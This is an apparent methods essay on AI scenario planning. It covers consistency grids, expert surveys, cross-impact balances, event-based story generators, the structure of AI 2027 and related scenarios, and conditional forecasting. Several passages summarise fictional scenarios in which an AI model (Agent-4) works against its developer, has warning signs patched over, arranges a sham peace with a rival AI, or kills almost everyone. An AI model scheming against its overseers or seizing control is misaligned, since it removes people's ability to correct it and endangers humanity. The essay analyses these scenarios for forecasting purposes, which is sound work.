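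The finished scenarios may still be good. CFG describes its method as pragmatic, acknowledges that judgements of plausibility differ, and revised the scenarios after comments from 20 outside experts. For instance, CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some reviewers thought a long, tense standoff was also possible, so it wrote both endings. Using the grid made the team consider combinations it might have overlooked, but doesn't show that the ten that resulted are plausible.

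### Fifteen million configurations and a survey

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) tried to replace some of this judgement with data. Of their 14 dimensions, six concern the technology, including its capability and the speed of takeoff. Three concern competition and the main risks, and five concern control, including who develops advanced AI and where. Each dimension has three or four values, which they call conditions.

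The study gives inconsistent figures of 47 conditions and 15,116,544 combinations. The published calculation multiplies four factors of 4 and ten factors of 3, which gives 15,116,544, but those factors add up to 46. The study's appendix also defines 46 conditions, and the survey spreadsheet, *AI Alternative Futures*, has 46 rows to rate. The total is therefore right and the 47 is a miscount. A 47th condition would have added at least 3.7 million combinations.

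The survey went to AI companies, universities, defence and intelligence analysts, and online forums on AI alignment. Respondents rated how likely each condition was and how much it would affect society and security. Kilian and colleagues received 79 sets of answers on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many people found harder to judge. They then worked in five steps:

1. They averaged the ratings for each condition. A fast takeoff, for example, got 0.88 for impact and 0.45 for likelihood.
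2. They paired conditions and averaged the scores of the two. Human-level AI (0.51 for likelihood) and a competitive takeoff (0.55) made a pair with a likelihood of 0.53.
3. They calculated correlations and drew networks of the conditions. Two broad groups appeared, one around slow or widely shared progress and one around a fast, centralised takeoff.
4. They sorted the pairs into four clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts items with similar numbers together. The user chooses the number of clusters.
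5. They assigned each condition to the cluster where it scored highest and wrote a story for each cluster.

The result was four scenarios:

| Scenario | Arrival of advanced AI | What happens | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | After about 2062 | Countries turn inward; an individual or small group finds a new approach to AI | Low to moderate impact, moderate likelihood |
| Accelerating Change | 2042–2062 | Western technology giants consolidate control faster than institutions can adapt | One of the more plausible |
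| Shadow Intelligent Networks | 2042–2062 | Many limited AI systems become powerful by working together across networks | Low impact, moderate likelihood |
| Emergence | Before 2042 | A sudden takeoff in a non-Western state during an arms race | Very high impact, somewhat unlikely |

The study sets out to use cross-consistency assessment, but its survey respondents had to judge each condition independently and were never asked whether two conditions could occur together. The study does remove some inconsistent pairs, but its only example is a condition paired with itself. It reports 1,120 pairs after this step, which is puzzling because 46 conditions allow only 981 pairs from different dimensions before any are removed.

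Averaging the likelihoods of two conditions can't replace the missing question of how likely they are together. In one condition, AI remains about as capable as it was in 2022, with a likelihood of 0.27. In another, AI goes from human level to superintelligence within days or less, with a likelihood of 0.45. These conditions contradict each other, so their joint probability is zero, but their average is 0.36. Averaging can also fail for compatible conditions. A combination can't be more likely than its least likely part, so human-level AI with a competitive takeoff can have a probability of at most 0.51, but the average is 0.53.

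Clustering by score also affected the content of the scenarios. Development in the United States or Europe had the highest likelihood of all 46 conditions, 0.78, but one of the lowest impacts, 0.20, compared with 0.66 for development in the Asia-Pacific region. This probably explains why the high-impact scenario takes place outside the West, although the survey provides no evidence that a fast takeoff is more likely there. A planner in late 2026 who expects an American company to automate AI research within a few years will find no such future among the four scenarios, although many of the 15 million combinations included it.

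### What expert ratings can justify

Ratings of single conditions still help in choosing which conditions to examine. Respondents gave an AI arms race 0.86 for impact and 0.67 for likelihood, and AI that seeks influence 0.84 and 0.65, so a scenario set that omits both should explain why. In the survey, people new to the subject gave more extreme and scattered answers than experienced respondents, which is a reason to report the groups separately. The closer agreement among experienced respondents doesn't show that they were right, because people who read the same papers may share the same mistakes.

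Such ratings cannot establish how likely a whole scenario is. Suppose the figures for an arms race and for influence-seeking AI are probabilities. The chance of both could then be anywhere from 0.32, if they coincide as rarely as possible, to 0.65, if influence-seeking AI appears only in worlds with an arms race. Narrowing the range would require asking experts how likely influence-seeking AI is *given* an arms race. With 981 pairs to ask about, few experts would finish the questionnaire.

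It is questionable to treat the figures as probabilities. The likelihoods for the three possible dates for advanced AI were 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43, which add up to 1.51 rather than 1, and the instructions in *AI Alternative Futures* told respondents that they were not making predictions.

Compatibility ratings support a more modest conclusion. If experts reject a pair and explain why, a writer has grounds to drop every configuration that contains it, and a reader who disagrees can put those configurations back. A vote for the most interesting scenarios, like the one at GO-Science, shows only that the voters found them interesting. None of these ratings shows that the list of dimensions was complete.

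### Cross-impact balances

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published another way of testing configurations, called cross-impact balances, in 2006. Experts score how each value of one dimension affects each value of the others, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). A configuration passes if, in every dimension, it contains the value that its other values promote most.

A toy example needs only three dimensions with two values each. A positive number pushes towards the value named at the top of the column, and a negative one towards its opposite:

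| If the world has … | Push towards fast AI progress | Push towards strict company controls | Push towards a licensing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | – | +1 | −1 |
| Fast AI progress | – | −1 | +1 |
| Weak company controls | +1 | – | −2 |
| Strict company controls | −1 | – | +2 |
| Voluntary commitments only | +1 | −2 | – |
| A licensing law | −1 | +2 | – |

The writer who filled in this table thinks fast progress tempts companies to cut corners but alarms legislators. Companies with weak controls lobby against a licensing law, and those with strict controls support one because it would bind their rivals too.

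The configuration of fast progress, weak company controls and voluntary commitments passes because each value is the one favoured by the other two. Weak controls and voluntary commitments push progress by +2, towards fast. Fast progress and voluntary commitments push company controls by −3, towards weak. Fast progress and weak controls push the law by +1 − 2 = −1, towards voluntary commitments.

A configuration with fast progress, strict controls and a licensing law fails because the controls and the law push progress towards slow, with a score of −2. Only two of the eight configurations pass. One is the race just described, and the other is its opposite, with slow progress, strict controls and a licensing law.

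A pair table that forbids only weak controls under a licensing law, as in the 27-configuration case, would have given a different answer, keeping six of the eight configurations. Fast progress under strict rules is among the six because its three values can coexist. Cross-impact balances discard it because the scores suggest it would not last. That is useful to a writer who wants futures that could persist for a decade, but less useful to one interested in transitions, since the year after a government passes a strict law may be both unstable in this way and dangerous.

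A cross in a pair table rules out a combination, whereas other influences can outweigh a score of −3, so scoring could fail to exclude a true contradiction. Scores also have a direction, while a pair table has a single cell for each pair. In the toy table, a licensing law affects the speed of progress differently from how progress affects the law.

This detail makes the result sensitive to individual scores. Suppose the writer decides that fast progress would frighten legislators badly and raises its push towards a licensing law from +1 to +3. The total push towards a law in the race scenario becomes +1, so that scenario fails, which removes half of the set and leaves only the slow, strict future. A careful writer would therefore vary the doubtful scores and see which configurations still pass. The workload is also heavy, since the 46 conditions of Kilian and colleagues would need 1,962 scores,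 two for each of the 981 pairs.

### Letting a computer choose a varied set

Both methods may leave too many futures to read, and neither describes how the world would reach any of them. Polyscene, the 2026 program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, addresses both problems by building stories from possible events. The analyst describes the present situation, the events that could happen, what must be true before each event, and what each actor wants. The analyst also lists incompatible pairs of values and sets the maximum number of events in a story. The program then returns one story for each distinct outcome it can reach within that limit.

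The program's forbidden pairs work like the crosses in Ritchey's table, except that they apply after every event and not just at the end. The program also rejects stories in which an actor does something that serves none of its aims, or an event is unconnected to the rest. In a simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise, there are 14 possible stories with at most three events, counting the one with no events, but the program returns only two. In one, a war leads to an oil embargo, and in the other, the oil producers' cartel splits and the importing economy grows.

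In a larger test, Abdelwahed and colleagues asked which wars might break out among six countries, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, each either at war or not, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 conceivable outcomes. Limited to five events, the program could reach eight of them. These included each of the three wars that broke out among the six countries over the next five years. In a test on the Suez Canal route, the program found the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

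This is weaker evidence of foresight than it sounds, because the researchers wrote the rules after the wars had happened. They present the exercise as an illustration rather than an independent test. The results also depend on the limit on the number of events. The program reached five outcomes with a limit of four events and 11 with a limit of seven, so an outcome may be missing only because its story was one event too long.

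Nobody has to rank the stories by likelihood, so strange futures are less likely to be neglected in favour of familiar ones. But the program can only use events that the analyst has thought of. For AI, the analyst would have to write rules for events such as a company publishing its model's weights, a theft from a data centre or a government passing a licensing law, and specify what every government and company wants. Much of the disagreement described so far would reappear in those rules.

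The program also counts two outcomes as distinct even if they differ on only one driver. A planner who wants a few very different scenarios needs a stricter test, and may still have to choose among several sets that pass it. The 18 consistent configurations at the start of this section yield eight equally varied sets of three scenarios that share no values. One set includes superintelligence built by a company with minimal controls under voluntary commitments, while another includes superintelligence under outside audits and a verified treaty.

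## Arranging a scenario over time

Each of the 18 consistent configurations describes a single moment. A government also needs to know the order of events, because a licensing law passed a year before a dangerous model exists does far more good than the same law passed a year after. Some writers describe one future date (an end-state scenario), and others describe events period by period (a pathway).

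### Pictures of 2030 and the routes to them

GO-Science's five scenarios describe end states in 2030, with an outlook to 2040, so a department can check a policy against all five without following five long stories. But the department can't tell from a description of 2030 whether it has to act in 2027 or can wait until 2029. GO-Science also expects the real future to contain elements of every scenario and perhaps to move from one to another. A country could be on course for Slow Burn in 2028 and still end up in Take-Off, and a planner would want to know what that change might look like.

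A pathway can include such turns, but there are too many pathways to list. If the world can be in any of the 18 configurations in each of four periods, there are 18⁴ = 104,976 possible sequences, though some make little sense. Seven of the 18 configurations have AI that automates coding, seven have AI that matches top experts and four have superintelligence. If capability never falls from one period to the next, 20,997 sequences remain. If the writer also knows the starting point, say one of the seven with automated coding, 2,248 remain, which is still far more than anyone could write or read.

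Writers therefore build a path one step at a time. From a known start, three more periods require three choices, each among at most 18 continuations, so the writer weighs no more than 54 possibilities. But early mistakes carry forward. If the writer picks an unlikely continuation for the second period, the third and fourth periods depend on it, and nobody has looked at the alternatives.

### How *AI 2027* came together

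Daniel Kokotajlo and his four co-authors wrote *AI 2027* in chronological order. They started with the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next and wrote that period, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again, which they did many times, according to the print edition. Starting again lets a writer add early causes for later events. In the finished story, for instance, the leading company's security in early 2026 is too weak to stop a hostile state, and a year later China steals its best model.

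The writers also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the development of advanced AI, and on comments from over 100 people. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* gives other counts of the exercises, from "more than a dozen" to "over 30".

The story rests on less evidence as it goes on. Up to the end of 2026, the writers mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 they assumed faster progress than those trends implied, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, and at the slowest pace they would last until the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project starts its exercises in April 2027 because it considers this the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

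The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its numbered models. Its Chinese rival is called DeepCent. Five rows capture most of what happens before the two endings diverge:

| | 2026 | Jan–Feb 2027 | Mar–May 2027 | Jun–Jul 2027 | Aug 2027 | Sep–Oct 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Agent-1 codes well but fails at long tasks | Agent-2 nearly matches the best research engineers | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | Most human researchers have nothing useful to add | AI dominates AI research | Agent-4 beats every human AI researcher |
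| Research multiplier | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Internal governance | Security improves but can't stop a hostile state | Company keeps Agent-2 secret | Safety team can't confirm Agent-3's goals | Company releases a smaller Agent-3 a week after giving it to outside testers | Company and officials agree on an emergency shutdown system | Safety team asks to shelve Agent-4 |
| External governance | US military expands its contracts | Military and intelligence staff join the security team | Staff need security clearances | Rivals ask for regulation but the President backs OpenBrain | Government wiretaps staff and plans to seize rivals' data centres | Congress sends subpoenas; officials join an Oversight Committee |
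| US–China relations | China pools its AI research | China steals Agent-2; US retaliates with cyberattacks | A spy still sends secrets to Beijing | Not described | US rebuffs talks on arms control; both sides consider military action | China joins calls for a pause |

The multiplier applies only to better algorithms, which the writers credit with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes total progress only about five times as fast.

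Setting the story out like this makes it easy to find gaps that a reader of the prose alone could easily miss. China, one of the story's two main countries, is absent in June and July, while OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 4 to 10. The August chapter partly fills this gap. By then, DeepCent has deployed the stolen model and trained it further, but is moving at half OpenBrain's pace because it lacks chips.

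### Why the periods shorten and then lengthen

AI 2027 divides 2026 into three periods of about four months each. From January 2027, each period is one month. The capability milestones also get closer together. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August, a superintelligent AI researcher in November and general superintelligence in December. AI 2027 dates each step by estimating how long the software work would take people without AI, then shortening the estimate to allow for AI's help. If a step would take people four years, working 25 times faster on average would cut it to about two months.

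Even monthly periods become too long as algorithmic progress speeds up. At a multiplier of 1.5, a four-month period in 2026 contains as much algorithmic progress as humans alone would make in six months. September 2027, at a multiplier of 50, contains more than four years' worth. Keeping the amount at six months' worth would require periods of less than four days. Periods that short would suit the capability row but not the rows about governments, because governments rarely do much in that time.

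After the October 2027 branch point, the AI Futures Project's race ending continues month by month to December 2027, then gives 2028, 2029 and 2030 one chapter each. The slowdown ending continues month by month until November 2028. The race ending probably uses longer periods because people have fewer decisions left to make. It describes December 2027 as "probably the last month" in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future, while in the slowdown ending they still have a treaty to negotiate and an election to hold. The pace of research can't explain the longer periods, since AI advances faster in the race ending.

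### One vote, two endings

At the branch point, OpenBrain's researchers have evidence, but no proof, that Agent-4 is working against the company. DeepCent is two months behind. The Oversight Committee's ten voting members must decide whether to keep using the model. They vote 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of only two members switching sides.

| | Race | Slowdown |
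|---|---|---|
| Capability | Superintelligence in December 2027 | Superintelligence in April 2028 |
| Research multiplier | 250 in November 2027, 2,000 in December | 20 in October 2027, 200 in February 2028 |
| Internal governance | Quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem | Outside experts join; new models reason in readable English; committee members can read one another's AI logs |
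| External governance | Officials come to depend on the AI's advice | President shuts down five rivals' projects, raising OpenBrain's share of world AI computing power from 20% to 50% |
| US–China relations | US refuses a pause; in 2029 the two countries' AIs arrange a sham peace | No deal in December 2027; treaty in July 2028 |
| By the end of 2030 | AI has killed almost everyone | People are alive and rich, but a small committee may hold lasting power |

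By the scenario's dates, the slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months compared with the race, and the company spends much of that time training less capable models that people can monitor.

Comparing the two endings is a poor way to judge how much the committee's vote matters, because the slowdown ending also depends on alignment research succeeding within a few months. The AI Futures Project concedes that its technical assumptions in that ending are optimistic. Separating the effect of the vote from that of the research would require a third ending, in which the committee votes to slow down but the research fails.

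The two endings were also written differently. The writers reached the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular result. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show how humans might stay in control from the same starting point. A note to *AI 2027* says this was harder because they were trying to get a good outcome from a difficult situation. The race ending is therefore their forecast, while the slowdown ending is their best guess at how events could go well after a slowdown.

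Other writers can add branches of their own. The AI 2027 team invites critics to start a new story from wherever they think the original first goes wrong, which is useful because critics must then name a particular step rather than call the whole scenario unlikely. The team has also revised its own premises. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only one month behind it and, unlike the slowdown ending, doesn't have the company shut Agent-4 down.

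### Shared openings at the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) drafted its scenarios year by year. Several began similarly, so CFG gave them the same opening "until a distinctive event happened". This spares the reader nearly identical accounts of 2026 and draws attention to the event that separates the scenarios.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells the stories in full. The endings of the slowest, The Plateau, share one opening, which runs from mid-2025 to mid-2027. Companies run short of good training data and investors lose interest. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, bets on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In the ending A Bright Winter, the new model is only slightly better, AI shares collapse and people get time to adapt to the tools they have. In Decentralised Mayhem, the bet works,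 and four months later a rival unveils an open model of similar ability, which leads to the wave of automated hacking.

The branch point in The Plateau is the result of a training run, whereas the one in *AI 2027* is a committee's decision. An official who reads *AI 2027* can ask how to influence such a committee. No one can decide whether a training run succeeds, so a reader of The Plateau who holds office has to prepare for both results and decide beforehand what to do if the run succeeds.

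The periods in the two endings are also uneven. Özcan and colleagues cover mid-2027 to early 2029 in one period in A Bright Winter, but divide roughly the same time into five in Decentralised Mayhem, where much more happens.

CFG also attached yearly figures to its stories. The figures for the largest training run start at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Each scenario has a yearly growth factor, from 2.5 in The Plateau to 3.5 in Take-Off, and a rate at which growth declines, from 0.7 to 0.9. CFG expects growth to slow because electricity, chips and data become harder to get and because very large clusters of chips have communication delays.

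For The Plateau, the growth factor is 2.5 and the rate of decline is 0.7. A reader can apply the 0.7 to the whole factor, which gives yearly factors of 2.5, 1.75, 1.23 and so on. Alternatively, the reader can apply it only to the part above 1, which gives 2.5, 2.05, 1.74 and so on. The results soon differ:

| Year | Whole factor declines (10²⁶ operations) | Only the part above 1 declines (10²⁶ operations) |
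|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 2025 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 2026 | 20.1 | 23.6 |
| 2027 | 24.7 | 40.9 |
| 2028 | 21.1 | 61.9 |
| 2029 | 12.7 | 84.3 |

CFG's wording favours the first reading, because CFG calls the 2.5 itself a "growth rate" and then lowers that rate. The first reading also fits A Bright Winter, in which companies train no new large models in 2028. But under that reading the largest run of 2029 is barely bigger than that of 2025, which is odd, because CFG presents its method as slowing growth rather than reversing it. Neither the wording nor the story shows which reading is correct, and by 2029 the two differ by a factor of more than six.

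The training run FrontierAI gambles on in 2027 is larger than either version of the trend allows. In the story, the largest public models of mid-2026 already took well over 10²⁷ operations to train, so a run five times as large needs well over 5 × 10²⁷. The trend for 2027 gives about 2.5 × 10²⁷ on the first reading and 4.1 × 10²⁷ on the second. CFG allows events to push a scenario off its trend, as in one ending where an invasion of Taiwan disrupts chip supplies and slows growth. But its list of such events omits the 2027 run, even though the whole scenario depends on that run. Scenario writers should recheck their figures whenever they change the plot.

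### Half-year steps in *A 2032 Takeoff Story*

Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, later wrote a slower scenario by himself over three Sundays. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* moves in half-year steps from January 2026 to December 2032, so it has 14 periods before its branch point. The early periods concern products, chips and robots more than dramatic advances in AI research. By late 2028, the four leading American AI companies together earn about 1% of world output. In early 2031, China learns to mass-produce chips with its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced type of machine for printing circuits.

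The superhuman coder arrives in January 2033, despite the title. The story then splits according to what kind of AI the leading company develops next:

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| New method | Brain-like algorithms that need about a thousandth of the data | Models that learn on the job from their users |
| Length of periods | One to three months | Half a year |
| First superintelligence | Summer 2033, in the United States | June 2035, in China |
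| Who controls it | Nobody, after its values drift | Chinese leaders |

Dean's default for the slow branch is about 18 months from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, but in the story it takes about 29. Most of the difference comes from about a year in which the US and China sabotage each other's data centres. US–China rivalry therefore slows capability progress in this branch, whereas in *AI 2027* it mostly speeds it up.

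Each branch combines a takeoff speed, a winner and an outcome. Dean warns readers not to infer that China is better at keeping AI under control. In his view, a fast takeoff favours the United States, which starts with more computing power, but leaves little time to make the AI safe. A slow takeoff gives China time to use its factories and robots, and whoever is ahead more time for safety research. These links are reasonable, but they are judgements, and the two branches leave out a slow takeoff that America wins and a fast one that China wins. One reader doubted the slow ending because even a country with far weaker industry might deter its rival with cheap, highly destructive weapons, in which case the United States would not have to surrender.

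At the end, Dean explains how to write such a scenario:

1. Sum up in a word or two what AI companies are working towards now. For *AI 2027* he chose "Agents & Coding", and for his own story products and making money.
2. Choose a few trends with several years of history, such as AI revenue or training compute, and extend them by three to ten years or more.
3. Mark two or three milestones on a timeline and guess how capable AI would be at each.
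4. Add the subplots that seem most important, such as robots or chipmaking, and the main actions of the United States and China.
5. Ask whether AI has fully automated coding by then. If not, go back to step 2 and continue the story.
6. Once it has, estimate how long superintelligence will take. A writer who is unsure can write one branch for a fairly fast takeoff and one for a fairly slow one, at the 30th and 70th percentiles.
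7. Decide who controls AI development and how willing they are to slow down, then write the ending.

The loop in steps 2 to 5 stops the writer from fixing the date of automated coding first and making everything else fit. One weakness is that trends are a poor guide to events that break them. Dean found the last step hardest because there are no trends left to extend, and he calls his own endings weak.

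He also reprints the instructions from a workshop that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland organised while planning *AI 2027*. Participants had two hours to write a scenario in five stages, starting in the present and ending either with superintelligence or with an explanation of why nobody would build it by 2074. The stages could be any length. In one suggested layout, the first stage ends in 2030, the second ends in 2040, and the other three all fall in 2041.

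The instructions include a good test for a finished story. The writer imagines a critic who complains that reality will never turn out like this. The writer agrees, but asks whether the critic can name a change that would make the story more plausible *without making it less specific*. This condition prevents the critic from just asking for fewer details.

### Rows that lag behind

When one row of a scenario changes, the others usually respond late, so writers who change every row in the same column can make a future look safer than it is. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, but Congress doesn't send its subpoenas until October, after a whistleblower has told the press about Agent-4. If each multiplier in the grid holds until the next one, the company makes 107 months (almost nine years) of algorithmic progress at the human-only rate in the seven months from March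 through September.

Some of this delay comes from secrecy. OpenBrain never releases Agent-2, so the public has no reason to demand a law about it. Britain's AI Security Institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but that means only public release, so the institute doesn't see Agent-2. A writer could shorten the delay by changing the external-governance row so that the agreement also covers models a company uses internally.

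Officials can also prepare measures before they need them. In August 2027 the White House plans how it might transfer rival companies' data centres to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act. In the slowdown ending, the President needs the computing power in November, and the transfer happens within the month. The treaty signed in July 2028 takes longer to have any effect, because both countries have to replace their AI chips with ones that can run only approved models. In October the new chips are still a minority, so a timeline that listed the treaty as "in force" from July would show its protection starting too early.

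A late response can also be useless. In Decentralised Mayhem, governments ban the publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations a few months after hackers begin using uncensored copies of such a model. The ban can prevent further releases, but nobody can take back the copies already online. By contrast, a government that is a few months late with unemployment benefits can still pay them. Writers should therefore choose the lag most carefully where a late response can't undo the damage.

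### When one row runs early

The dates in a published scenario stay fixed while forecasts change. *AI 2027* has been updated with dated notes instead of being rewritten. A footnote now gives its writers' medians at publication as 2028 to 2035. According to a July 2025 note, revisions to their forecast had pushed the median date for the superhuman coder back by a year and a half. Their forecasts moved earlier again during 2026. The AI Futures Project tentatively plans to update the forecasts every quarter, which is much less work than rewriting the story.

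Moving every date in an outdated scenario by the same amount doesn't work for events tied to the calendar. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes in October 2027, the treaty follows in July 2028, and the Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, wins the election that November. If AI progress slipped by 18 months, the committee would vote in April 2029, after the election. A different president might be in office, and the treaty could no longer affect the result. Construction of power stations and chip factories also follows its own timetable, because companies start building them years before they need them.

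A scenario is even harder to repair when one row runs ahead of the rest. In Dean's story, AI speeds up research at AI companies by 40% in the first half of 2030. Lifland and colleagues' estimate of the speedup in overall progress at the leading company was already 70% in November 2026. The two measures may not match exactly, but by the newer estimate this row is more than three years ahead of Dean's story.

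The same need not be true of Chinese chipmaking. Dean now thinks China will probably master advanced lithography later than in his story. If the superhuman coder arrives in 2027 or 2028, China will still be years away from the chip factories and the 200 million robots that put it ahead in the slow branch. Changing "2033" to "2028" at the branch point would therefore remove the main cause of that ending. Someone would have to rework the years before the branch to determine which country is ahead when coding is automated.

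## Using scenarios to make and question forecasts

A scenario told period by period is a series of separate claims, and a forecaster can give each one its own probability. In *AI 2027*, for example, China steals an American model early in 2027, a superhuman coder follows in March, and Congress sends subpoenas in October. Readers will know within months whether each event happened, so they can find out that the scenario has gone wrong before it reaches its ending.

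Writing down the chain of events also exposes assumptions that a date alone leaves unstated. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 may be assuming that no war cuts off the supply of chips and that no government slows the leading companies. A scenario writer has to include such events or visibly leave them out.

### Finding the step where people disagree

When two people disagree about a date, one can borrow the other's chain of steps and fill in different probabilities, as *All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting* suggests. Here is an invented example:

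| Step | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all coding at some company by 2028 | 60% | 60% |
| If so, AI does all AI research within another year | 70% | 10% |
| If both, superintelligence within another year | 80% | 80% |
| All three | 34% | 5% |

The two readers disagree widely about the outcome but agree about two of the three steps. They can stop arguing about coding and ask what evidence would show that AI is learning to choose good experiments.

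In practice, disagreements are often less tidy, because people divide the future up differently. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found this when it brought together people concerned about AI risk and people sceptical of it. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the questions most likely to change minds were mostly different for each group. The concerned group cared most about alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm, since theoretical arguments rarely persuaded them. Because the two groups shared no chain of steps, they could not simply compare their numbers step by step.

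### Scoblic and Tetlock's question clusters

The best-known proposal for combining scenarios with forecasts comes from Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), they argue that the two methods have opposite faults. Scenarios cover so much that a planner may not know what to do with them. For example, RAND's four scenarios for China ranged from "triumphant" to "imploding". Forecasts are precise but narrow, and even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away.

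Scoblic and Tetlock's solution is to write a cluster of short-range questions for each scenario. Every question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking for clarification. "Will China threaten American interests?" is too vague to pass. For the "triumphant" future, they suggest asking whether China's economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, or whether China will control a particular island in the South China Sea by the end of 2020. If forecasts for the whole cluster start moving in the same direction, planners have a warning before any of the events occurs.

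A question is useful in such a cluster only if a given answer is more likely in one scenario than in another. Suppose a planner gives each of two scenarios a 50% chance, and an event has a 30% chance of happening in the first and a 10% chance in the second. If the event happens, the probability of the first scenario rises to 75%. Even a dramatic event would leave both scenarios at 50% if it were 30% likely in each. Scoblic and Tetlock also want varied questions, because five signs with one underlying cause provide little more evidence than one sign.

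For a future with a verified AI treaty, a cluster of questions might include whether the United States and China will both publish counts of their AI chips by the end of 2027, and whether either will admit foreign inspectors to a data centre by the end of 2028. These steps would be better signs of such a future than friendly statements at a summit, which are also common in futures without a treaty.

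Several groups have since tried versions of the idea. In 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a pause in AI development, built four scenarios for 2030 at a two-day workshop. Metaculus' *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts* describes how participants listed developments that might lead to each scenario and then forecast how policies would affect them. They gave a 51% or 68% chance that more than ten developers would be at the frontier in 2030, depending on policy towards AI hardware. On average, only five or six people answered each question, so one or two of them could have produced much of that gap.

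*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, turned the approach into a routine for RAND and Metaculus. Analysts break each scenario into drivers and observable signals, write forecasting questions about the signals, and revise the scenario when an answer contradicts one of its assumptions. This requires people to keep forecasting for years, which is hard to guarantee. The RAND programme behind the work has closed, and RAND keeps the programme's site only as an archive.

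### Questions that begin with "if"

A conditional question asks for a forecast on the assumption that something else happens. For example, if a binding US–China treaty on AI is in force by the end of 2029, how likely is AI to automate all coding by 2031? If no treaty is in force by then, nobody scores the answer. People who disagree about whether a treaty will happen can still compare their views on what it would do.

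Forecasters can also combine conditional answers into an overall forecast. If a treaty has a 10% chance, and the milestone has a 30% chance with a treaty and 70% without one, the overall chance of the milestone is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 70% = 66%.

Many published dates are conditional in this way. When Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. In December 2026 a panel of forecasters from the Swift Centre estimated how likely such a slowdown was. Oscar combined the two sets of forecasts in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. The 19% is the chance of a delay of at least a year, and including the panel's estimates made the median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later. The calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely whether TED-AI would otherwise arrive early or late.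 This is doubtful, because governments would have little time to reach an agreement if TED-AI were only a year away. Most of the delay may therefore fall in scenarios where TED-AI would have arrived late anyway.

A conditional forecast doesn't directly measure what a policy would achieve. Governments may sign a treaty *because* AI is advancing alarmingly fast, and then the treaty itself is a sign of fast progress. Imagine 100 possible futures, equally likely. The table counts those in which AI reaches some milestone by 2031:

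| | Treaty | No treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Fast underlying progress | 10 of 20 | 24 of 30 |
| Slow underlying progress | 0 of 5 | 9 of 45 |
| All futures | 10 of 25 (40%) | 33 of 75 (44%) |

A treaty lowers the chance from 80% to 50% where progress is fast and from 20% to 0% where it is slow. The totals in the bottom row differ by only four points because most treaties in this example occur in the fast futures, where the chance is higher. A planner who wants to know the treaty's effect has to ask about fast and slow futures separately.

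Forecasters can also use conditional questions to state in advance what a piece of evidence would mean, which makes it harder for them to explain away an awkward result later. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up if models achieved certain results on tests of research ability.

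### Conditional trees

Someone still has to decide which conditional questions are worth asking. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method for this at FRI, using the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events that would change it considerably and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The events formed a tree, typically with branches at 2030, 2050 and 2070. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters judged all 75, taking about a minute over each, and the researchers then chose 13 questions for a longer survey, with about 20 minutes per question.

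To compare the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each one's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their mind. Write *U* for extinction and *c* for the event in the question. The value of information is

P(*c*) × D(P(*U*|*c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × D(P(*U*|not *c*), P(*U*)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new set of probabilities is from an old one. An event that would change everything scores low if it is almost impossible, and so does a likely event that would change nothing. The team divided each score by the highest possible one, which gives the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer should remove.

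For example, one forecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. The same forecaster saw a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be shutting many people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or the like, and put the risk of extinction at 10% if that happened. This event therefore accounted for half of the forecaster's total extinction risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). The question about this event scored 25% of the maximum.

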